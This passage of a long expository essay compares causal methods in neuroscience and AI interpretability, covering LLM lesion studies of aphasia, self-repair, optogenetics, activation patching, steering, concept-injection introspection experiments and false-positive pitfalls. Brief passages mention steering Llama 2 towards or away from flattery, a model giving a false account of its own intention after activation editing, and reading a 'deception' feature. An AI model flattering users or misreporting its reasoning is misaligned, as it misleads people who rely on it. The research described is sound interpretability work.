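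Roll and colleagues at Stanford studied free text instead of single words and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they zeroed weights in one matrix of one layer at a time and collected 112,426 outputs. They compared these with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of patients' speech that also includes people without aphasia, who produced 1,000 of the texts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the symptoms in both sets.

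| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The model figures include runs with mild damage and some with none, which lowers them but can't explain why loops were four times as common in the models as in people. Part of the reason may be that the models always picked the most probable next word, which encourages loops. The researchers found that symptoms of repetition depended on this setting. Symptoms also combined differently in models and people. In a subset that speech therapists had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia reflects how the human brain in particular learns and processes language, and isn't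 simply the result of damage to any language system.

Both groups could be right about their own measurements. The South Carolina group searched for damage that makes a model resemble a given patient and found it, while the Stanford group measured the usual effects of damage and found that most lacked such a resemblance. The Stanford measurement is more useful for learning about a model from its lesions, because a search discards the lesions that don't match. Picture naming also limits how the model and patient can differ, since a one-word answer can't drift off topic or repeat itself at length.

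The studies disagree even about which layers matter. Fridriksson and colleagues found that LLaVA's first five layers withstood damage fairly well and that errors of meaning peaked around layers 8 to 20 of 40. In the smaller models, Roll and colleagues found that early layers were the most necessary and that damage to layers beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that in the July experiments on LLaVA, damage to early layers stopped the model from responding.

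The October study tries to reconcile the two camps. Its researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary speech, types of aphasia, and "model scrambles", the brackets and loops that only a broken program produces. They then searched for attention heads, the separate processing units in a transformer's attention layers, whose removal makes the model's output resemble a chosen type of aphasia, such as Broca's. The search zeroes each head alone and ranks the heads by how far this moves the output towards the chosen type. It then removes more and more heads until the classifier gives that type a probability above 0.5, and restores any whose removal proves unnecessary. Across 11 models, this worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, storytelling task and target. On the seven models used to compare methods, it succeeded in 38 of 42 cases, against 2 of 42 for the earlier method from Li's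 group.

The paper's own results make it hard to accept its claim that these sets of heads are circuits for distinct language functions. Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. On other prompts, the damaged models' language got worse in general, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. A double dissociation requires each lesion to spare something that the other destroys, and these lesions mostly do that only on the text used to find them. Adding a direction computed from patients' transcripts worked better, producing the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts.

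### Redundancy and self-repair

Roll and colleagues also tried a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing one layer's weight matrix caused no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers at once. One explanation is redundancy, which also limited what Morcos and colleagues could learn by deleting single units.

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each copy a name from earlier in the text, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them does.

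| Heads left in place | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100% |
| A only | 100% |
| B only | 100% |
| Neither | 0% |

A researcher who removes one head at a time finds no effect twice and concludes that neither head matters. Removing both abolishes the behaviour.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and others studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the end. Ablating all of these heads together reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over.

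Unlike A and B in the example, which both work all the time, the backups here change what they do once the main heads are gone. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and others found it in whole layers. After they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more. The model had not been retrained, so the later layers were applying the same weights as before to a different input.

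Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs across several families of language models, though it is usually partial and varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Part of it happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before predicting a word. If removing a head shortens that vector from 10 to 8, the rescaling makes everything left in it count 25% more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this can restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. So a small drop in performance can mean the part did little, or that it did a lot and something else made up for its removal. To tell which, a researcher has to measure what the part contributed before its removal as well as how much performance dropped afterwards.

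### Sudden silencing and slow recovery

A lesion can also make a part look more important than it is. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) compared two ways of removing the same brain area. One subject was the zebra finch, a bird that learns a single courtship song and repeats it for life. An area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the song.

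When the researchers silenced Nif suddenly and temporarily, the song was badly disrupted. When they destroyed Nif permanently, the song suffered at first but recovered within days. Recordings from HVC showed that losing its usual input disrupted HVC's own activity, and that the song recovered as this activity returned to normal over the following days. The sudden loss of song was therefore an off-target effect and did not show that Nif was essential to the song. The researchers found a similar mismatch in rats, where temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted a learned movement that recovers after permanent damage.

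This matters for newer methods such as optogenetic silencing, which are attractive mainly because they are fast. It also matters for ablation, which is always sudden. A trained network's weights stay fixed during the test, so the downstream parts can't adjust over days as HVC did. Self-repair may compensate immediately, but only as far as the existing weights happen to allow.

Researchers could imitate the finches' recovery by briefly retraining the rest of the network after an ablation. If performance came back after very little training, the removed part's function was probably not essential. Longer retraining could build a new solution, though, and then researchers would learn nothing from the recovery about how the intact network worked. Permanent lesions in animals are ambiguous in the same way. If a finch's song returns after Nif is destroyed, Nif may still contribute to singing in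 a healthy bird.

### Removing parts in combination

Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag used a network to test how far lesion studies can be trusted. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), they lesioned the units and connections of a small network that played a classic arcade game, first one at a time and then in many combinations. They could then compare the usual inference from single lesions with results from a far more complete set of lesions, a comparison no neurologist can make. Single lesions gave a biased picture of what each element contributed and missed contributions that the combinations revealed.

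They divided the credit using the Shapley value from game theory. If all the parts are removed and then restored one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the performance it adds when restored, averaged over all possible orders. In the example with two redundant heads, whichever head is restored first adds 100 points and the other adds none. Each head therefore gets 50 points, whereas single lesions gave both heads zero.

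The Shapley value has a blind spot of its own. Suppose instead that the model needs both A and B to answer. Now the first head to return adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each again gets 50. To tell the cases apart, let $v$ be the percentage of correct answers with only the listed heads in place, and calculate

$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

For the redundant heads, this is 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100. For heads that need each other, it is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +100. A negative result means the parts can substitute for each other, and a positive result means they work together.

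Such measurements soon require a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher can test all 10,296 pairs of them. But there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible combinations of all sizes, so for larger groups researchers have to test a sample or use other evidence to decide which parts to remove together.

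## Controlling activity: from optogenetics to activation patching and steering

Removing part of a brain or a network shows what the rest can do without it. Experimenters can answer more specific questions if they can also switch the part on, choose when to do so, or change what it transmits. Neuroscientists gained some of this control in 2005, when Edward Boyden, Karl Deisseroth and others used flashes of light to make genetically altered neurons fire. Researchers can get the same control over an artificial network with a few lines of code.

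### Switching neurons on and off with light

Optogenetics depends on opsins, light-sensitive proteins that many species make. Channelrhodopsin, from algae, is a membrane channel that opens under blue light and lets positive ions into a neuron, which makes it fire. Halorhodopsin, from a salt-loving microbe, pumps negative chloride ions in and keeps the neuron silent. *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* (Allen, Singer and Boyden, 2015) explains that mammalian brains already contain the molecule these proteins need to absorb light, so researchers only have to supply the gene.

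Researchers usually deliver the opsin gene with a virus injected into one brain region. The virus also carries a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on only in certain types of cell. Many promoters are too long to fit into a virus, so researchers often use mice bred to make an enzyme called Cre in the chosen cells, and a virus whose opsin gene switches on only in cells that contain Cre. They commonly wait four weeks for the neurons to make enough of the protein. An optical fibre then brings in the light. Each flash acts within milliseconds, so an experimenter can silence a region for one second of one trial and leave it alone in the next.

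The light itself can change how neurons behave. The review *Optophysiology* reports that light at common settings heats the tissue by 0.2 to 2°C, and that light alone has suppressed firing in one type of neuron. Researchers therefore shine the same light on control animals whose neurons carry a harmless fluorescent protein instead of the opsin. *Effects of Optogenetic Suppression of Cortical Input on Primate Thalamic Neuronal Activity* reports that neurons changed their firing in these controls too, although the laser was weaker than in earlier studies. The researchers could otherwise have mistaken this change for an effect of the opsin.

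Controlling for light does not catch every fault. Allen et al. describe mice engineered to carry channelrhodopsin in the neurons that release acetylcholine. The inserted DNA happened to include a complete extra gene, which altered the animals' behaviour even with the light off. Comparing light-on with light-off trials in the same mouse would miss this, because the gene is present in both.

*Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress* (Sullivan, 2016) compares optogenetics with older techniques. An animal needs time to recover from a lesion, and its brain may reorganise during that time. Drugs are hard to confine to one place. Electric current works as fast as light, but it excites neurons of every type near the electrode, as well as fibres passing through. Electrical stimulation can still give informative results. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes an experiment in which monkeys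 sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating one auditory area biased their choices towards the category that matched the stimulated cells' preferred frequency, but stimulating a neighbouring area did not.

Some neuroscientists have claimed that optogenetics proves both necessity, by silencing neurons, and sufficiency, by activating them. Sullivan disagrees. Her main example is the rat study by Otchy and others, in which sudden interventions and permanent lesions gave opposite answers. Only the lesions revealed that the sudden interventions were misleading.

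### Separating rival explanations

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used optogenetics to study what maintains a movement plan in a mouse's short-term memory. The mouse feels an object with its whiskers, waits, and then licks left or right for water. During the wait, neurons in a premotor area on both sides of the brain fire in a pattern that predicts which way the mouse will lick.

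Silencing the area briefly and then releasing it can separate several explanations, because each makes a different prediction about what happens after the release.

| Explanation | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own plan, without help | Plan lost on that side | Plan lost |
| Each side keeps a copy and can restore the other's | Plan returns | Plan lost |
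| Neither side can keep the plan alone | Plan lost on both sides | Plan lost |
| Another region supplies the plan to both | Plan returns | Plan returns |

The plan quickly returned after the researchers silenced one side, but not after they silenced both. Only the second explanation predicts both results, and either experiment alone would have been consistent with at least two explanations. The researchers also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain its activity independently. Hu and colleagues recommend the same strategy for artificial networks, where researchers often report that a component matters without asking which arrangement of components would make it matter.

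A later study, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), complicates the result. The researchers recorded from both sides at once while silencing one. On average, the mice still chose correctly in 77.3% of trials after silencing, compared with 83.9% without it. In some mice, each side kept its plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side also abolished the plan on the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left.

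These mice had felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the object on the left, the asymmetry reversed. So the second row of the table describes the average mouse well but some individuals poorly. Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights may differ in the same way, so a circuit found in one needs to be checked in the other.

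### Permitting a behaviour and carrying its content

Silencing a brain area can also stop a behaviour without revealing what the area contributed. Cutting a radio's power or its aerial makes it go quiet, but only the aerial carries the programme. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) similarly separate instructive from permissive areas in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. An instructive area provides information that the brain uses to perform the task, whereas a permissive area provides no such information but may supply steady input that another area needs to work normally. The song area Nif in Otchy's finches appears to be permissive.

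Quintana and his co-authors designed a three-stage test and applied it to the primary visual cortex of 13 mice that had learned to report faint patterns. They first silenced the area on a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials. Then they left the silencing light on throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, performance had largely recovered. Finally, they went back to silencing the area on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned.

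The last stage is the informative one because it suggests that the visual cortex does more than keep some other area at its working level. If that were all it did, the other area should have adjusted during the six days and then coped with the occasional trial. The adjustment does not seem to have worn off overnight, since the mice did not start the six sessions badly. The researchers conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for the information and use another route when it is unavailable.

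The light reduced firing by only about three quarters, so the mice might instead have learned to use a weaker signal from the same area. But mice with their visual cortex removed also recovered much, though not all, of their ability, which is evidence against this explanation.

Instructive parts are easier to distinguish from permissive ones in an artificial network than in a brain. If a unit outputs the same number for every sentence, setting it to zero may ruin the model's answers, but replacing its activation with the one from a different sentence changes nothing. If a unit encodes whether the subject is plural, the same replacement makes the model answer as if it had been given the other sentence. Neuroscientists cannot yet do this with a brain, because they would have to record the exact activity of a whole population in one trial and replay it in another.

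### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the general form of this replacement. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and a numerical measure of the model's answer, here its score for "are" minus its score for "is".

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the second prompt. This is the altered run.
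3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, at one token, with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Measure the answer, and repeat from step 3 for every other component of interest.

Researchers usually express the result as the fraction of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}$$

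If the scores are 3 in the clean run, −1 in the altered run and 2 after patching, recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Recovery is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean answer, though values below 0 and above 1 also occur.

The recovery figure depends on the measure. If "are" and "is" are the only two candidates, the three scores correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for "are", which give a recovery of about 0.9. Hu and colleagues warn that results also vary with how researchers alter the prompt. Swapping one word for another produces activations that the model might have on ordinary text, while adding random noise to a word's embedding may not.

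Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, by putting an altered activation into the clean run. The original version tests whether a component's clean activation is enough to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether the answer depends on that component. If two attention heads are redundant, restoring either one brings back the whole answer, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who ran only the original version would therefore call each head all-important, while one who ran only the reverse would call each irrelevant.

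Recoveries also need not add up to 1. If one attention head passes its information to another, patching either head alone may give a recovery of 0.75. A high recovery therefore means that the information passes through that head, which may not be the head that computes it.

### Causal mediation analysis

Statisticians had already studied the same problem in people. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks. It might do so by lowering blood pressure, in some other way, or both. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland, and in 2001 Judea Pearl, defined the two contributions exactly. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the outcome for treatment $x$ (1 for the drug, 0 for none) when the intermediate variable, or mediator, has the value $m$. Let $M(x)$ be the value the mediator takes under treatment $x$. Then

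$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

The indirect effect depends on $Y(0, M(1))$, the outcome for someone who takes no drug but has the blood pressure the drug would have given them. Nobody can observe this outcome, because the same person cannot both take the drug and not take it, so statisticians estimate it under assumptions they cannot fully test.

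In an artificial network, the researcher can run both versions and copy the mediator from one to the other, which is what activation patching does. With the clean prompt as the treatment, the scores above give a total effect of 3 − (−1) = 4 and an indirect effect of 2 − (−1) = 3. Recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Measuring the direct effect requires another run on the clean prompt, with the component held at its altered activation. If that run scored 1, the direct effect would be 1 − (−1) = 2, and the direct and indirect effects would sum to 5, more than the total. The sum can differ from the total in this way when the mediator's effect depends on the rest of the input.

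In 2020 Jesse Vig and others used mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. GPT-2 gives "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that". The researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", recorded the activations, and then ran the original sentence with single units set to their values from the "man" version. They also tested attention heads, using sentences about two people with different occupations. The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, about ten of the 144 heads together had roughly as much effect as all 144.

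Kevin Meng, David Bau and others used the same logic in 2022 to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave a larger version of GPT-2 about a thousand statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the altered run, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", until the model stopped predicting "Seattle". Then they restored one activation at a time.

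On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered as many as 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and his co-authors concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts about the subject and retrieve them as the model processes the subject's name. They then changed one weight matrix in such a layer to make the model output a different fact, and this often worked, even when they reworded the question. For a time, many researchers took the successful edits as confirmation of the tracing results.

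### Steering

Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it. A common recipe averages a layer's activations over examples with and without some property, and uses the difference as a direction:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a layer with two units averages (4, 3) over polite texts and (1, 7) over rude ones, $v$ is (3, −4). At $\alpha$ = 0.5, activations of (2, 6) become (3.5, 4), which lies close to the polite average. At $\alpha$ = 5 they become (17, −14), far from anything in either set.

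The nearest equivalent to switching neurons on with light came from image-generating models. In 2018 David Bau and others found groups of units that corresponded to trees or doors. Switching off the tree units removed trees from the generated scenes. Switching on the door units added doors to buildings but not to the sky, so the effect depended on what the rest of the network was generating. In 2023 Nina Panickssery and others steered Llama 2, a language model, towards or away from flattery and other traits, using directions they computed from pairs of contrasting answers. Safety researchers now also use steering to audit new models.

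Anthropic gave the most public demonstration of steering in May 2024, when it held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can influence what the model writes about, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, because its activation never gets that high without intervention.

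Steering is also less dependable than such demonstrations suggest. Daniel Tan and others reported in 2024 that the same steering direction could have the intended effect on one input and the opposite effect on another. In 2025 a benchmark called AxBench compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, and asking for it in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods it tested. Steering is still useful for research because it can show whether a particular direction inside the model has an effect, which a prompt cannot.

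### Asking a model about an inserted representation

Steering puts a known representation into a model, so it can also test what the model reports about itself. A chatbot's account of its own thoughts proves little, since chatbots are trained on countless human descriptions of thinking. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

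In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the difference to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported something that seemed related to loudness or shouting. On trials without an injection, it reported nothing unusual.

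Lindsey requires the model's report to be correct, to depend causally on the internal state, and not to be inferred from the model's own output. In the example, the model mentioned an injected thought immediately, before the injection could have affected any text for it to read. If a researcher stimulates the direction for "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation makes that word likely. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought makes this explanation less plausible, because making "love" more likely would not by itself lead the model to answer "yes".

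At the most favourable layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The other models Lindsey tested did so less often. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that injected concepts don't occur in training or normal use.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also inserted the "bread" direction into its activations from before the reply, it said it had intended the word. Its account of its intention therefore drew on its earlier activations, and altering those activations could make the account false.

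Two studies from 2026 extend the detection result to other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false positives. The result isn't fully independent, because Lindsey is a co-author. The prompt, printed in an appendix, states that half of the trials will contain an injection, so a model that merely guessed would have produced many false positives.

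A rate of 0% on trials without an injection doesn't rule out that the injection itself makes the model more inclined to say yes to anything. To check, a researcher can ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" during an injection. If the model names the right concept, that would also be hard to explain as a mere inclination to agree.

The other study calls the naming into question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models and found that the models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to say what. When the models guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. These results fit better with a model that registers a disturbance and then searches for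 a plausible description than with one that reads the inserted thought. They don't show that Claude works the same way.

In 2008 Daniel Huber and others had run a similar experiment on mice, training them to choose one water port if they felt light-driven activity in their cortex and another if they did not. One spike in each of about 300 neurons was enough for the mice to detect. They could not report what the activity felt like, and nobody concluded that they had identified its content.

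### Whether these methods came from optogenetics

The 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes the obvious similarity between optogenetics and these methods when it discusses setting artificial neurons to chosen activations. But researchers were already using the methods by then, and the essay compares the two fields without claiming that one had learned from the other.

Activation patching and steering seem to have origins outside optogenetics. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* cites experiments from 1987 and 1988 in which researchers disabled parts of small networks, well before anyone controlled neurons in a brain with light. Vig and his co-authors took both the definitions and the name of their method from causal statistics, and Meng's group followed them. Steering resembles the word-embedding arithmetic that became famous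 in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and others subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman" and got a result close to the vector for "queen". Lindsey describes concept injection as an application of steering.

Lindsey's career suggests that neuroscience had some influence. He studied theoretical neuroscience before he joined Anthropic, and a Jack Lindsey, probably the same person, co-wrote the 2021 study of mouse hemispheres. Inserting a known signal and asking the subject about it is a natural idea for someone with that training. But the influence is more on the choice of question than on the technique.

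Millière and Buckner offer a better explanation for the resemblance, based on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. In that account, $X$ directly causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists try to meet this condition in animals with drugs, gene knockouts, brain stimulation and optogenetics, and AI researchers try to meet it in networks with ablation and patching. Researchers in any field who look for causes inside a complicated system will probably arrive at similar methods.

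Patching came from statistics, which gave interpretability researchers precise definitions of direct and indirect effects but not experimenters' knowledge of how interventions go wrong. Allen and his co-authors had catalogued many such errors by 2015, and researchers working on artificial networks later ran into several of the same kind.

### Activity that never occurs naturally

When light activates a population of neurons at once, they fire in unison, which they may never do on their own. Stimulating a neuron for too long can even silence it. *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons* warns that strong manipulation can push the cortex towards epileptic activity or near silence, so that the same change has different effects than it would in a normally active brain. The result may then apply only to the abnormal state.

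Very strong steering can produce activity that never occurs in normal runs, and so can noise in the altered run. Patching avoids part of this problem because the inserted value comes from a real run, but the combination of values may still be new. If two units always show either (1, 0) or (0, 1), patching only the first can produce (1, 1), a pair that never occurs normally even though each value does.

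Neuroscientists have begun to look for interventions that disturb natural activity less. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes "within-manifold" perturbations, which move a population's activity only to states that resemble its natural ones. These are hard to carry out in a brain because they require separate control of many neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can easily control each unit separately and record as many natural activations as they like for comparison. It is harder to decide how far from the natural activations is too far, because layers have thousands of dimensions and even a large sample leaves most of that space empty.

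### Effects through a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single feature direction in a layer. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can produce a convincing result for the wrong reason.

A network with three hidden units can illustrate the problem. It is supposed to output the same number it receives. Units 1 and 3 both copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, so unit 3 has no effect on it.

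A researcher suspects that the direction (0, 1, 1) carries the number. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces only the part of the activations along this direction with the corresponding part from a run on 5. That part has the same value in units 2 and 3, equal to the average of their activations. The average is 0.5 in the run on 1 and 2.5 in the run on 5, so the patch adds 2 to each of the two units.

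| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the direction carried the number. But the network computes its answer through unit 1, which the patch did not change. Unit 3 supplied the information about the input, and unit 2, which is normally dormant, passed it to the output. Patching either unit alone would not change the output, because unit 2 is 0 in both runs and the output does not depend on unit 3.

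Makelov and his co-authors found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer strongly affected the answer, but replacing that layer's entire output had little effect. This is a warning sign, because a whole layer should normally matter at least as much as one direction within it.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad. When a feature is spread over several units, a good direction may also include components that have no effect downstream, so it would fail the test too. They attributed the worst cases to how Makelov's group had searched for directions. The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how often a direction found by a sensible search will work this way, and a single patching result cannot settle that.

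Optogenetics can fail in a similar way. Researchers sometimes shine light on the far ends of axons to activate one connection between two areas, but the spikes can travel backwards to the cell body and from there along other branches to unintended areas. Allen and colleagues suggest blocking the intended target with a drug. If the behaviour still changes, the effect must have taken another route. The equivalent check in a network is to freeze the supposed route during the patch, which can be done exactly.

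### Located in one layer, edited in another

Meng's tracing experiment appeared to locate facts in certain layers, and the editing experiment appeared to confirm this. If a fact is stored in a particular layer, changing the weights there should work best. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and others tested this in 2023 by tracing many facts one by one, editing each at several layers, and comparing the results.

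The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer far from the one where tracing had located it. Some layers were better for editing than others, whichever fact was involved. Hase and his co-authors also tried other definitions of editing, including some closer to what tracing measures, and found at best a weak relationship.

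The tracing can still be right, because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing measures which activations can restore an answer after noise has corrupted the subject. Editing tests where a weight change can force a new answer, and a strong enough signal will do that from many points in the model. Makelov's group also proposed a more specific mechanism, in which a small change to one weight matrix can have the same effect as patching a direction. An edit may then succeed through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use to recall the fact. Successful edits are therefore poor evidence about where a fact is stored.

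In Parkinson's disease, too, treatment can work at a different site from where the problem originates. The movement symptoms come largely from the death of dopamine-producing neurons in the substantia nigra, but surgeons who treat them with an implanted electrode usually place it in the subthalamic nucleus. The treatment works because the two structures belong to the same network, and doctors don't take its success as evidence that the disease originates in the subthalamic nucleus.

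## Checking for false findings

Researchers took successful edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact, although the edits would often have worked at other layers too. They can catch this kind of error by testing a method on systems where they already know the right answer. The method should find the mechanism in a system known to have it and find nothing in a system that lacks it.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

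Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They asked the salmon which emotion each person was feeling, then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 appeared to respond to the photographs, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

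The researchers had counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, one test in a thousand gives a false positive on average, so 8,064 tests should give about eight. Sixteen is not surprising either, because neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives come in clumps.

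At the more familiar threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $m$ tests at threshold $\alpha$ is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

which is already 64% for 20 tests at 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests it lowers 0.05 to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but also hides many weak real effects. A milder method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

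$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ results, where $q$ is the share of false findings the researcher will tolerate. With 1,000 tests and $q = 0.05$, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value and 0.0005 for the tenth smallest. Ten p-values of 0.0004 would therefore all be accepted, although the Bonferroni correction would reject every one of them.

Bennett's group applied a correction of each type to the salmon, and no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. Every major software package for brain imaging already offered such corrections. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues report that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in NeuroImage in 2008 used one, compared with 9 of 42 at a conference poster session. A large majority of the researchers at that session had skipped the correction, although in Live Science's *Dead Salmon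 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett calls those who skip it a minority.

A correction can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. In 2016 Anders Eklund and others analysed brain scans of people at rest as if the people had been doing tasks. With some common settings, the software found at least one "active" cluster in up to 70% of these analyses, although its correction should have kept the rate at 5%. The salmon study would not have revealed this problem, because no activity remained in its results after correction.

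### Circular analysis and reverse inference

In circular analysis, a brain imaging researcher selects voxels because they show a strong effect and then measures the strength of the effect on the same data. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this error. Suppose a study of 16 people correlates a personality score with the activity of every voxel and keeps the voxels with p-values below 0.001. With 16 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.74 in size to pass. The selected voxels will show an average correlation of at least 0.74 in size even if the trait is unrelated to brain activity. In that case, measuring the same voxels in new people would give a correlation near zero.

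An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by picking the attention heads with the largest effect on a set of prompts and then reporting the size of the effect on those same prompts. The remedy is to measure the effect on new prompts, which are far easier to get than new patients or volunteers. This step matters because the lesions that imitated Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia on the text used to find them almost never did so on other prompts.

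*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a broader form of circular reasoning, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery. For example, someone might report that two brain regions form a functional unit because their activity is correlated, when the regions are neighbours and neighbours are usually correlated. Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies. To avoid it, researchers have to compare a new finding with what known facts already predict, not only with chance.

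Reverse inference is the step from "this region is active" to "this person is feeling an emotion". Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve emotion and 30% of those that don't, and that a fifth of all tasks involve emotion. Out of 100 tasks, the region will be active in 12 emotional ones and 24 others, so only a third of the tasks that activate it involve emotion. A researcher who concludes that a language model is deceiving someone because its "deception" feature is active makes the same kind of inference, but the feature may also respond to novels about swindlers.

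### Explanations of random networks

In interpretability research, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a network whose trained weights have been replaced with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a fully randomized copy, averaged each layer's activations over the words, and found the main directions in which the averages varied. Without correction, several of these directions correlated at the 5% level with whether the review was favourable. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

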